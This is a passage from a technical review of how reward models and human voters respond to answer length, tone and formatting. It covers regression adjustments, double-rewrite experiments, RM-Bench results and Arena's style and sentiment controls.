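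The researchers varied length by instruction, so this slope does not depend on which models happen to be both wordy and good. It still includes the effect of the content that a detailed answer adds. Adjusting the scores of all ten models left the ranking on real reports unchanged (rank correlation 1.00) and changed it slightly on the standardized cases (0.93). In the standardized cases, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 0.453 to 0.407 and Kimi-K3 rose from 0.442 to 0.456, taking second place from it.

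The reference length looks like an important choice, but it has no effect on a comparison between two groups. Each group's average shifts by the same constant, and

adjusted gap = raw gap − slope × (average length of A − average length of B)

When scores have a floor, it matters whether the floor is applied before or after averaging. The clinical benchmark raises each negative adjusted score to zero before averaging, so a long answer that already scored near zero escapes most of its length penalty. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that graders for HealthBench Professional average the adjusted scores first and clip only the final mean, so each response's full penalty counts toward that mean.

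A published length penalty also gives developers a reason to optimize for it. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system of cooperating medical models whose average answer fell from 4,383 characters to 2,789 after it was told to aim for 2,000 to 3,000. The shorter length alone reduces the penalty by 0.047. The paper's data also cast doubt on a constant penalty per character. Average scores on the grading criteria rose from 0.47 for answers under 2,000 characters to 0.68 for those of 2,000 to 3,000, but only to 0.71 for those of 4,000 to 5,000. All these scores come from checklists that a language model applies, so neither the penalty nor the reference length carries over to a reward model's scores. The same procedure can be used if the researcher estimates the slope separately for each reward model.

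### Length and sentiment together

Nearly all of this work adjusts for length only. Singhal and colleagues' buckets, Ghazaryan and Dönmez's matched sentences, length-controlled AlpacaEval and the clinical penalties include no measure of sentiment. Dubois and colleagues note that other biases could be added to their equation as extra terms. Huang and colleagues also calibrated for markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, but not for sentiment. *SEAL* estimated the reward for positive sentiment without adjusting for length, and Christian and colleagues adjusted for sentiment in single-token responses, where length cannot vary. Regressions on human votes have included both length and sentiment, but they describe voters' preferences rather than reward scores.

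Adding sentiment to a length adjustment is hard to do well. When Huang and colleagues calibrated for both length and markdown, the average gain was 2.58 points, better than for markdown alone (1.86) but worse than for length alone (2.93). They suggest that the two features overlap, and that their method weights both equally when choosing neighboring responses. Sentiment would raise the same difficulties, and sentiment scores are also noisy, whereas token counts are exact. If warm responses also tend to be long, the regression will therefore attribute some of the effect of warmth to length.

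A researcher can see how much it matters whether the adjustment is attributed to length or sentiment by fitting the paired regression with no style terms, with length alone, with sentiment alone, and with both. If the adjusted gap is about the same in the last three fits, the attribution hardly matters. If the gap depends on which terms are included, the researcher should publish all four estimates and the number of pairs that are nearly equal in both length and sentiment.

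## Experiments that rewrite the same response

Regression and matching use only existing responses, while a rewriting experiment creates new versions of them to compare. For example, to test whether a reward model scores longer responses higher, a researcher has an editor (usually a language model) expand a 100-word reply to 200 words, then scores both versions with the reward model. Both versions answer the same prompt, so if they also make the same points, the difference in score measures the effect of the extra words.

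Language models asked to change one feature of a response usually make other changes too. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten a film review, it also removed leftover web-page code. When they had it lengthen a casual question about a video game, it also spelled out the abbreviations and made the sentence more formal. The rewrite's score therefore reflects these extra changes as well as the intended one.

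Tidying a response can greatly affect its reward score. Wu and colleagues applied 28 kinds of edits to a standard test, including random typos, extra spaces around punctuation and paraphrases. None of these edits should change which of two responses is better. A conventionally trained reward model scored the better chat response higher 93.6 per cent of the time before the edits and 78.3 per cent afterwards. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by 5.0 points.

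### One rewrite or two

Reber and colleagues' solution is to rewrite each response twice. They call the method RATE, for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. Let W be 1 for responses that have the attribute under study, such as being long or positive, and 0 for the rest. Let Re(y, w) be the editor's version of response y with the attribute set to w. The naive estimate uses no rewrites:

naive = mean of R(x, y) where W = 1 − mean of R(x, y) where W = 0

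This is simply the raw gap between, say, long and short responses. The single-rewrite estimate compares each original with its edited version:

- where W = 1: R(x, y) − R(x, Re(y, 0))
- where W = 0: R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, y)

The double-rewrite estimate replaces the original with a version that the editor has changed and then changed back:

- where W = 1: R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))
- where W = 0: R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

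Averaging over the responses with W = 1 gives the effect among those that already have the attribute, and averaging over the rest gives the effect among those that lack it. The overall effect is the average of the two, weighted by the number of responses in each group.

A published example shows the difference:

| Version | Has the attribute | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | −7.6 |
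| Rewrite | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | −5.6 |

With one rewrite, the attribute seems to lower the score by 2.0 points (−7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0), but with two, it makes no difference (−5.6 − (−5.6) = 0). Restoring the attribute did not lower the score again, so something else that the first edit removed must have caused the original's low score.

The direction of the bias from a single rewrite depends on whether the edit adds or removes the attribute. Suppose that every edit also polishes the response, raising its reward score by k points. The estimate is then the true effect plus k when the edit adds the attribute, and the true effect minus k when the edit removes it, because the polished version is the one without the attribute. These errors cancel in the overall average if both kinds of edit are equally common and add equal polish. They don't cancel if the researcher only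 makes responses longer, or if originals with the attribute need more or less cleaning up than those without it.

### The assumptions behind the double rewrite

To prove that double rewriting works, Reber and colleagues treat a response as having three parts: the attribute W, features Z that the editor leaves alone, such as the topic and language, and features ξ that it may change by accident, such as punctuation and phrasing. They make two assumptions. One is that the score is a sum in which the accidental features have a term of their own:

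R(x, y) = R₁(x, W, Z) + R₂(x, ξ)

The other is that each rewrite draws new accidental features at random from the same distribution, whichever way the editor is changing the attribute. For a response that starts with the attribute, the expected double-rewrite difference is then

[R₁(x, 1, Z) + E R₂(x, ξ″)] − [R₁(x, 0, Z) + E R₂(x, ξ′)] = R₁(x, 1, Z) − R₁(x, 0, Z)

where ξ′ comes from the first rewrite and ξ″ from the second. Their terms have the same average and cancel, leaving the effect of the attribute. The argument for responses that start without it is the same.

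The theorem also requires that scores are bounded, that the prompt-response pairs are independent draws from one population, and that this population contains both kinds of response. The three averages are then unbiased, and their random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses halves it.

The first assumption allows the effect of length to depend on the topic. For example, a longer tutorial may score higher while a longer greeting scores lower. The assumption does not allow the effect of length or tone to depend on the accidental features. A reward model would violate it if, for instance, it penalized typos more in a solemn letter than in a cheerful one.

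### Tests on known and unknown effects

Reber and colleagues tested whether the method recovers an effect of zero by using an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They artificially linked this attribute to typos. One of their sample reviews begins with "Imagine" and contains scrambled words such as "aer" and "yoru". The reward model ArmoRM scored the original 0.0642, a clean rewrite beginning with "Picture" 0.0961, and the version rewritten back to "Imagine" 0.0950. The estimated effect of the vowel is therefore −0.032 when the original is compared with the first rewrite, but only −0.001 when the two rewrites are compared. In another sample, GPT-4o corrected only the opening sentence and left the other typos in place. These typos still cancelled out because both rewrites contained them.

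In another test, a sentiment classifier served as the reward model. It scores reviews by how positive they are, so lengthening a review should have little effect on its score. Reber and colleagues built eleven collections of 9,148 reviews each. In the first, half of the positive reviews were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. As the correlation between length and sentiment grew, the naive estimate attributed a large effect to length, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. The test edited length, with sentiment as the correlated attribute, so it does not show that editing tone leaves length unchanged.

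The true effects of length and sentiment on a real reward model's scores are unknown, so estimates can't be checked against them. Reber and colleagues applied the method to three such models and charted the effects in standard deviations, without listing the values. The naive estimates were too large for length and too small for sentiment. A researcher who adjusts a group comparison with slopes from unedited text would therefore tend to subtract too much for length and too little for sentiment. FsfairX gave higher scores to longer responses, but the effect was smaller than the naive estimate suggested. OffsetBias, a model designed to correct FsfairX's biases, showed no remaining preference for length but gave lower scores to complex language.

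The second rewrite can change the result substantially. Reber and colleagues published ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations for laypeople. The average effect of length across these eight answers was 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are too few to settle the size of the effect, but the difference is consistent with the results they charted for the full collection.

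The estimated effect of length can even change sign between a single and a double rewrite. An answer about why shaking one's limbs after a stretch feels good scored 0.113 at about 70 words. It scored 0.127 when rewritten to about 115 words, and 0.138 when that version was shortened to about 55. Length therefore appears to raise the score by 0.013 in the single rewrite and lower it by 0.011 in the double rewrite. The final version is also more concise and better organized than the original, and the double-rewrite estimate includes those improvements in the effect of length.

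Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewrites to compare reward models with people. They lengthened answers to 100 questions and then shortened them again. On average, four reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1 per cent of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7 per cent. Only 89 pairs had a clear human majority, so the human figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, much smaller than the 26-point gap between the models and people.

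The longer versions may have contained new information. In one illustration, the longer version of a sentence on the benefits of exercise adds "at least 30 minutes daily" and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. The instruction was to make the response longer and change nothing else, but editors often add facts when they have to lengthen a text.

### Why tone is harder to edit

An instruction to sound warmer invites the editor to add a greeting, some reassurance or a closing wish, and an instruction to sound cooler invites it to delete them. This breaks the assumption that accidental changes have the same distribution in both directions. If b is the reward per extra token, the double-rewrite estimate becomes

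tone effect + b × (average length of warm versions − average length of cool versions)

In an invented example, each extra token adds 0.003 points to the reward, the warm versions have 240 tokens, and the cool ones have 200. The estimated effect of warmth is then 0.12 points too high. More responses or further rewrites will not remove this error, because the editor adds words when it warms a text and cuts them when it cools one. The remedy is to specify the same length for both versions and discard any that miss it.

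Tone edits can also change the facts. In one of Reber and colleagues' samples, an answer listed what a degree in criminal justice enables a person to do. When asked for negative sentiment, GPT-4o wrote that the degree does *not* enable a person to do those things. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the text positive again. The double-rewrite effect of 0.070 is more than nine times the average for eight sampled film reviews, probably because the negative version no longer answers the question properly. In another sample, GPT-4o changed a list of popular vegetables into a list of unpopular ones.

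Rewriting can also add sentiment to neutral text. For example, one chatbot asked whether the user wanted to fold clothes so that they were "always the same size", and two rewrites changed this to "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues therefore checked samples by eye and kept only datasets in which positive and negative sentiment were consistently well defined, a condition that many chatbot answers do not meet.

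Reversing a response's sentiment and then changing it back may not restore its original intensity. One film review praised a "well crafted film" but called its story a jumble of subplots. After GPT-4o made the review negative and then positive again, it praised a "beautifully crafted film" and had only compliments for the plot. The final version is more emotional than the original and gives a different opinion of the film. Because these edits switch between negative and positive, they measure the effect of the direction of sentiment. Studying intensity requires a neutrally worded version and an emotional version that are both positive or both negative.

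Finally, an editor cannot restore information that it no longer has. In one sample for a different attribute, helpfulness, the original response lists five hit songs. The unhelpful version has only an introductory line about songs from the 2000s, and the version rewritten to be helpful again still names none. The three versions scored 0.102, 0.059 and 0.068, so the estimated effect of helpfulness was 0.043 with the single rewrite but 0.009 with the double rewrite. The same can happen when the editor shortens a long answer and then has to lengthen it. Reber and colleagues did not show the editor the prompt, which made it harder to tell what was essential.

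### Correct and incorrect answers in different styles

A preference for a longer version is easier to judge if the longer version is known to be wrong. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model scores three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false version raised its score to 4.66, an increase 19 times as large as the drop caused by the error.

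The benchmark extends this comparison to 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. Each has a correct or otherwise preferable answer and a worse one, and both come in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with markdown formatting. GPT-4o removed the formatting to make the plain versions and summarized those to make the concise ones. Comparing every good version with every bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues sort them into three kinds:

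- easy, where the good answer has the more elaborate style
- normal, where both have the same style
- hard, where the bad answer has the more elaborate style

If style had no influence, the three accuracies would be about equal. These are some of the 2024 results, in per cent:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
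| OffsetBias-RM-8B | 84.6 | 72.2 | 50.2 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT-GSHF-v0 | 88.4 | 66.5 | 33.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

Skywork had the highest average accuracy, but it did slightly worse than chance on hard comparisons, and on those in mathematics it was right only 28.4 per cent of the time. SOLAR, a chatbot that the benchmark uses as a reward model, shows the opposite pattern, which suggests that it scores plainer answers higher.

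OffsetBias looks less successful here than in the double-rewrite test, with a 34-point gap between easy and hard accuracy, compared with 43 points for FsfairX. Both results can be right, because the easy and hard categories combine length, detail and formatting, while Reber and colleagues changed only length and used different texts. A researcher interested in length alone should use only the comparisons between concise and detailed plain text.

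Even these comparisons change more than length. For the general-knowledge prompts, good answers average 351 tokens in detailed plain text and 40 in the concise version, so the concise version has to omit information. Bad answers are also longer than good ones in the same style, averaging 406 tokens in detailed plain text, so the normal comparisons in this category are not matched on length. Summarizing a wrong answer could also remove its error, leaving two correct answers to compare. Liu and colleagues used human annotators to check the general-knowledge answers, and tests or known solutions for programming and mathematics, but checking the full answer does not guarantee that the error remains in the summary.

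Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *AdaJudge* (2026). The benchmark's styles do not include tone. A version that included tone would pair correct answers in neutral language with wrong answers in warm language.

### Tests that add tone to fixed content

Most such experiments test language models that judge answers by following written instructions. *BiasScope* (2026) defines sentiment bias in these judges as a systematic preference for positive or negative feeling, which can lead them to undervalue neutral answers that are more accurate. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), which tested six judges for twelve biases, found that they responded inconsistently to sentiment.

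Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. They took answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and made a favorable and an unfavorable version for each of seven suspected biases. They then had seven language models score all the versions from 1 to 10. The table gives the average changes from the original score for one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B.

| What changed | Favorable version | Unfavorable version |
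|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | +0.17 | −0.07 |
| Wordiness | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Claim about what other reviewers thought | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Claim about how carefully the answer was revised | +0.78 | −0.57 |

Sentiment had little effect compared with a sentence about other reviewers' opinions. However, the instruction for the favorable sentiment version called for a few objective, neutral and scholarly terms, so the +0.17 reflects academic wording rather than warmth. Most of the benchmarks also consist of questions with definite answers, such as school mathematics and science, where tone should matter little to the score. A warm reply to a grieving person might get a very different result. Xu and colleagues had people confirm that the sentiment and wordiness edits preserved the quality of the answers, but they compared originals with single rewrites, so these figures may partly reflect polish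 added by the rewriting.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' closest test uses agreeable replies to 100 prompts in which a user states an opinion. The editor makes a reply validate the user's view and mirror the user's language, then removes those passages. People chose the agreeable version about half the time, and reward models chose it about as often. Language-model judges chose it roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time. The test partly measures warmth, but validating an opinion also changes the reply's content. The instructions also did not require equal length, although those for another attribute, vagueness, did.

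Reber and colleagues' sentiment results and the unplanned changes of tone in *SEAL*'s rewrites remain the more direct evidence about reward models, but neither isolates the effect of sentiment intensity.

### A two-by-two experiment for comparing groups

Researchers can combine these methods to compare two response groups at equal length and intensity. Suppose group A argues for charging drivers to enter a city centre and group B argues against it, in reply to the same prompts. An editor writes a plain version of each reply that keeps every claim. From this version, the editor makes four more: short and neutral, short and intense, long and neutral, and long and intense. The researcher sets a target for each length, such as 120 and 240 tokens, and uses the same targets for both tones. Intense versions strengthen the original sentiment, so a hopeful reply becomes more hopeful and an angry one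 angrier.

As in the double rewrite, the comparison excludes the originals so that all four versions have been through the same number of edits. The longer versions should use fuller wording without adding claims, because otherwise the experiment measures a preference for information. Averaging scores over several rewrites of each version reduces the influence of any one phrase that happens to score well.

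With invented average scores, the results might look like this:

| Version | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, neutral | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Short, intense | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Long, neutral | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Long, intense | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

The adjusted gap, averaged over the four versions, is 0.3. Length adds 0.45 points on average (2.375 for the long versions against 1.925 for the short ones), and intensity adds 0.3. But the average gap describes this reward model poorly. A's lead is 0.1 or 0.2 in three of the versions and 0.7 in the fourth, so the model mainly favors arguments for the charge when they are long and passionate.

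The gap is meaningful only if the edits preserved the content. Automatic similarity scores are too lenient to check this. Wu and colleagues required some of their edited texts to have a similarity of at least 0.7 to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical, but changing "able" to "unable" in a long answer would probably pass. For a stricter check, the researcher can list the claims in each original and have someone who does not know the purpose of the study mark each one as present, missing or contradicted in every version, and note any new claims. The same person can also record which side each reply takes. If any version of a reply fails, the researcher should drop all four versions and report how many replies were dropped from each group, since an editor that is worse at making one side's arguments sound neutral would otherwise skew the comparison.

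The researcher also needs to check tone. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), a language model scores a response's emotional tone from 0 to 5, where 5 is highly positive. The rating instructions describe 0 as negative in one place and as "not positive" in another, so it is unclear where a neutral response belongs. The scale also measures whether the feeling is positive or negative rather than how strong it is, so the researcher needs a separate question about intensity.

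The design suits groups that differ in the opinions they defend or the people they mention. It works less well for comparing authors. If group A comes from one chatbot and group B from another, having a single editor rewrite everything removes much of the wording that distinguishes them. If the editor is also the model that wrote group A, it may change A's replies less than B's. Repeating the rewrite with an editor from a different developer would show how much the reward gap depends on the editor, but it would not restore the original wording. For such groups, a regression on the unedited responses keeps more of the differences the researcher wants to compare.

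## What human votes show about length and tone

Reward models learn to predict which of two responses people will choose. If people choose longer and warmer responses, a reward model that scores those responses higher may just be predicting people's choices correctly.

The most widely cited record of such choices comes from Arena, the voting site whose tone labels came up earlier. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous chatbots, and votes for one answer, a tie or "both bad". The site reveals the chatbots' names only after the vote. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) reports that visitors had cast more than 4.2 million votes by October 2025.

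### Style control

Arena ranks chatbots with the Bradley-Terry model, in which each chatbot has a single strength β. In August 2024 the research group that then ran the site added terms for style, a method set out in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z is the relative difference between the two answers, (A − B) / (A + B), in one feature (the number of tokens, headers, bold passages or lists). LMSYS then normalized the features to make the γ coefficients comparable. With the style terms in the equation, β describes how strong a chatbot is when its answers match its opponent's in style.

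| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has the largest effect on votes. If normalizing means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer that is one standard deviation longer than an equally strong chatbot's answer has a 56 per cent chance of beating it. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length, so most of the apparent effect of lists was due to length.

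This regression gives every chatbot its own strength, so the length coefficient depends on whether a chatbot does better than usual when its answer is long relative to its opponent's, not simply on whether better chatbots write more.

Some chatbots moved a long way in the overall ranking:

| Chatbot | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
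| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Claude 3 Opus rose two places when length was controlled for and eight when markdown was, even though length has by far the larger coefficient. How far a chatbot moves depends on both how unusual its style is and how much voters care about that style. Similarly, sentiment may have a small effect on reward scores in general and still account for most of the gap between two groups of responses that differ greatly in sentiment.

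### Sentiment control

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to tone. The site's operators had noticed that newer chatbots sounded more emotional and wanted to know whether this helped their ranking. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, to give the chatbot's side of each conversation one of five tone labels, then added tone and an emoji count to the regression. In a second version, they left out length and markdown and kept only tone and emojis.

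| Feature | With length and markdown | Tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Length | 0.2381 | – |

Voters favored positive tones whether or not the regression included length and markdown. Including them, however, shrank the coefficient for "very positive" by 32 per cent and those for "positive" and "neutral" by 44 per cent. Part of the apparent preference for warmth is therefore a preference for long, well-formatted answers, which is a good reason to adjust for length and tone together. Emojis made almost no difference, though the labeling model's input included them and they may have affected its tone labels.

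The length coefficient is about eight times the one for "very positive". That comparison probably understates the effect of tone, because normalizing shrinks the coefficient of a label that few answers receive. For the same reason, the near-zero coefficient for "very negative" does not show that voters were indifferent to that tone.

With all the controls applied, Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Arena criticized Meta for not making clear that its Llama model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model's drop suggests that some of this optimization went into style, but tone may explain only a small part of the drop, because the controls also covered length and markdown.

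### Strong feeling and the direction of feeling

LMArena also counted how often answers with one tone beat answers with another. Each figure below is the percentage of votes the row's tone won against the column's tone.

| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65 | 54 | 40 | 43 |
| Negative | 35 | – | 36 | 29 | 22 |
| Neutral | 46 | 64 | – | 41 | 36 |
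| Positive | 60 | 71 | 59 | – | 45 |
| Very positive | 57 | 78 | 64 | 55 | – |

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 per cent of the time, and beat mildly negative ones 65 per cent of the time. Arena suggests that this comes from requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insult. It also concludes that voters tend to prefer answers that express positive or negative emotion to dry ones. The table supports this for negative emotion only when it is strong, since mildly negative answers lost to neutral ones 64 per cent of the time.

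From the most negative tone to the most positive, the win rates against neutral answers are 54, 36, 50 (by definition), 59 and 64 per cent. Describing this pattern requires both the direction and the intensity of the tone. A straight line fitted to a signed sentiment score would miss the rise at the negative end. A measure of intensity alone would group mild irritation, which wins 36 per cent of the time, with mild friendliness, which wins 59 per cent. Within each direction, the stronger tone wins more often, by 5 points on the positive side and 18 on the negative.

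If half of group A's responses are very positive and half very negative, while all of group B's are neutral, adjusting for average signed sentiment changes nothing. Yet at these win rates, A would win about 59 per cent of the votes for its tone alone. A reward model trained on such votes could learn the same pattern, and a researcher comparing the groups would mistake it for a preference about content.

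However, these raw win rates probably exaggerate the effect of tone. If the coefficients from the full regression are read as log-odds for switching labels, changing an answer from neutral to very positive raises its chance of winning from 50 to only 51.4 per cent. Accounting for the normalization would raise that somewhat, but most of the gap between this and the raw 64 per cent probably comes from the length and formatting of the very positive answers and from which chatbots wrote them.

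Correctness can also be confounded with tone. LMArena's example of a very negative answer is a blunt but correct reply that Egypt never crossed the Golden Gate Bridge and that the question is nonsense. Its example of a negative answer corrects the user's wording of a riddle about Sally and her brothers, then wrongly gives Sally seven sisters instead of one. Two examples can't establish a pattern in the rest of the data, but if blunt answers are often correct rejections of silly questions, voters may be rewarding the correctness.

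In Caoui's analysis of about 129,000 English-language battles from 2024 and 2025, voters preferred positive answers to neutral ones and strongly disliked negative ones. This confirms the positive half of the pattern. The analysis cannot confirm the rest because it uses only three tone labels, and the negative label covers everything from mild criticism to intense hostility.

### Two other collections of choices

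Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI systems, runs a similar ranking inside its own chat application, where users compare two answers partway through a conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which is unrelated to the *SEAL* study of Anthropic's data, found that an answer won 67 per cent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20 per cent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. That leaves about 13 per cent for ties, so the longer answer won roughly 77 per cent of the votes that picked a winner.

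Scale AI's ranking adjusts for length, markdown and loading time. The length adjustment alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. The report mentions tone as a possible influence on votes, but the regression doesn't control for it.

In Anthropic's preference data, by contrast, chosen and rejected responses barely differed in length or tone. Oprea and Bâra found that the chosen responses averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words. Sentiment separated them even less well. Its correlation with being chosen was 0.017, which means the chosen responses were more positive by about 0.03 standard deviations. For politeness markers, the correlation was −0.007.

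Anthropic's annotators had little chance to show whether they cared about style, because most of the length differences within pairs were close to zero. In contrast, Showdown compares chatbots from different companies, and some of their answers differ by thousands of tokens. A small average difference between chosen and rejected responses can mean that people have no preference or that the responses they compared differed little. To tell these apart, a researcher needs the win rate at a given difference in length, which Scale AI reports.

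The measurements may also have hidden some of the difference. Oprea and Bâra's printed samples contain the whole dialogue, and the two versions differ only in the assistant's last reply. If they measured length on these texts, the 16 extra characters belong to a reply much shorter than 940 characters, so the relative difference is larger than it looks. The shared text would also dilute a sentiment score. Their sentiment scores cluster at the two ends of the scale, which hides real differences.

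*SEAL* used a better measure, labels from a language model, and found that the chosen replies in the same dataset were more positive than the rejected ones by at least 0.08 standard deviations, more than twice Oprea and Bâra's figure.

A feature with a weak average difference can still be useful to a reward model. When Oprea and Bâra added response length as an input to their best reward model, the share of pairs it ranked correctly rose from 72 to 75 per cent. They attribute gains like this to interactions, meaning that length can help in combination with other features even when it predicts little by itself.

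Finally, the people and their prompts differ. Caoui describes Arena's visitors as researchers, engineers and keen early adopters, and mathematics and coding make up 21 per cent of the English battles in that analysis. Showdown has fewer technical prompts (12.4 per cent coding and 4.0 per cent reasoning), and about 60 per cent of its users took part in three comparisons or fewer. The dialogues in Anthropic's data include requests for cruel pranks and advice on heavy drinking, where the choice may depend on safety rather than style. Caoui finds that tastes vary with the prompt even on a single site, with complex language helping answers in mathematics and coding but usually hurting practical advice. An estimate from one of these sources of how much people like length or warmth may therefore be wrong for a reward model trained on another.

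### What Arena's ranking adjusts for in 2026

In 2025 LMArena said it would soon add sentiment control to every category of the ranking, but it does not seem to have done so. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* has no entry for this up to 26 October 2026, and Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control, but not with sentiment control.

Arena's ranking for ordinary chat appears to control for style by default. This is an inference from Arena's August 2025 announcement that its search ranking would default to the plain Bradley-Terry model because style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes the data Arena released that summer, which include token and markdown counts for style control but no tone labels.

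Arena has since added terms to the regression. In May 2026 it began to count votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats, and found that these votes favored the answer on the left and chatbots from the same company as the earlier replies. The regression now adjusts for both. A chatbot's default rank in late 2026 reflects a comparison at equal length and formatting, but a warm tone can still raise it. The ranking is therefore only a partial check on a reward gap adjusted for length and sentiment intensity, because it doesn't adjust for sentiment.

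### A bias to remove or a taste to respect

LMSYS aims to separate style from substance. In its example, one chatbot is accurate but terse, while another is less accurate but writes long, flowery, nicely formatted answers. Voters may well pick the second, and their votes would mislead a developer who wants accurate answers. On this view, a reward model that learns the voters' taste for style has learned a bias, even if it predicts their votes perfectly.

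Caoui instead counts tone, formatting and readability as part of what users get from a chatbot. By this analysis, the value users got from chatbots rose by 38 to 54 per cent between July 2024 and July 2025. Better core abilities account for 71 per cent of the gain in coding, but presentation accounts for 44 to 47 per cent of the gain in practical guidance. Over roughly the same period, the share of positive answers on Arena grew from 12 to 18 per cent, and the average answer grew from 563 to 995 tokens. If Caoui is right, removing style from the reward would discard something people value.

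Both readings assume that the regressions measured a taste for style, but LMSYS warns that they may have measured quality as well. For example, a step-by-step explanation makes an answer longer and may also make it more likely to be correct. LMArena gives the same warning about positive tone. Caoui's estimates have this problem too, because they use each chatbot's general abilities as a proxy for whether a particular answer was correct. If a chatbot's warmer answers are also its better ones, the estimated effect of warmth would include some of the effect of quality.

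Such a coefficient can be misleading, as loading time shows. In Showdown, slower answers won more votes after adjustment for length and markdown. Scale AI doubts that people enjoy waiting, and suggests that they take a delay as a sign of careful thought or that some unmeasured quality explains the pattern. Caoui, who had no data on loading times, found that voters liked reasoning models less than the models' test scores would predict, and attributed this to the models' slowness. That explanation implies that delay loses votes, the opposite of Scale AI's first suggestion. Neither dataset can settle the matter because nobody varied the delay on purpose.

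Liu (2026), in *chatbot arena analysis*, predicted about 98,000 Arena votes from 11 features of style, of which word count was the strongest predictor. To reduce the influence of quality, Liu also compared only chatbots whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, and the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14. The drop suggests that much of the apparent preference for length came from better chatbots writing more. A score for flattery had no detectable effect in the full dataset.

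It probably overstates the point, though. If length itself wins votes, a wordy chatbot with the same win rate as a terse one must be worse in some other way, and this hidden disadvantage lowers the length coefficient in close matches. Arena's regression avoids the problem by estimating each chatbot's strength and the effect of length at the same time, and length still dominates. But it cannot control for differences in quality among a single chatbot's answers.

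In rewriting experiments, people mostly preferred the shorter version in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test but rarely chose Hu and colleagues' concise answers, which contained less information. Together with the votes on Arena and Showdown, these results suggest that people care less about length itself than about what longer answers usually contain. No comparable experiment has tested whether people vote for warmer answers when length and content are equal, so the evidence that they prefer warmth itself is mostly observational.

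A researcher can still test whether a reward model exaggerates voters' preferences by having it score the same pairs of answers that people voted on. Comparing how often the model and the voters pick the longer answer is not quite fair. People are inconsistent, which pulls their figure towards 50 per cent, while a reward model always gives the same pair the same scores. A model that picks the longer answer 75 per cent of the time may therefore favour length no more strongly than voters who pick it 65 per cent of the time.

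A fairer way to compare the votes with the reward model's choices is to fit the same regression to each, with length, tone and a measure of correctness as predictors, and divide the coefficients for length and tone by the one for correctness. Inconsistent voting shrinks all the coefficients by about the same factor, so it largely cancels out of these ratios. If extra length counts a tenth as much as a correct answer in the votes but half as much in the reward model's choices, the model overstates the voters' preference for length, whichever interpretation of that preference is right.

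## Reward models altered to ignore style, and the results of training on them

Developers who find that a reward model overvalues length can adjust its scores afterwards or change the model itself. A researcher comparing two groups of responses can score both with the original and altered models and see how much the gap between the groups changes. The meaning of that change depends on what the alteration removed, since it may leave some of the model's preference for length in place or remove other preferences as well.

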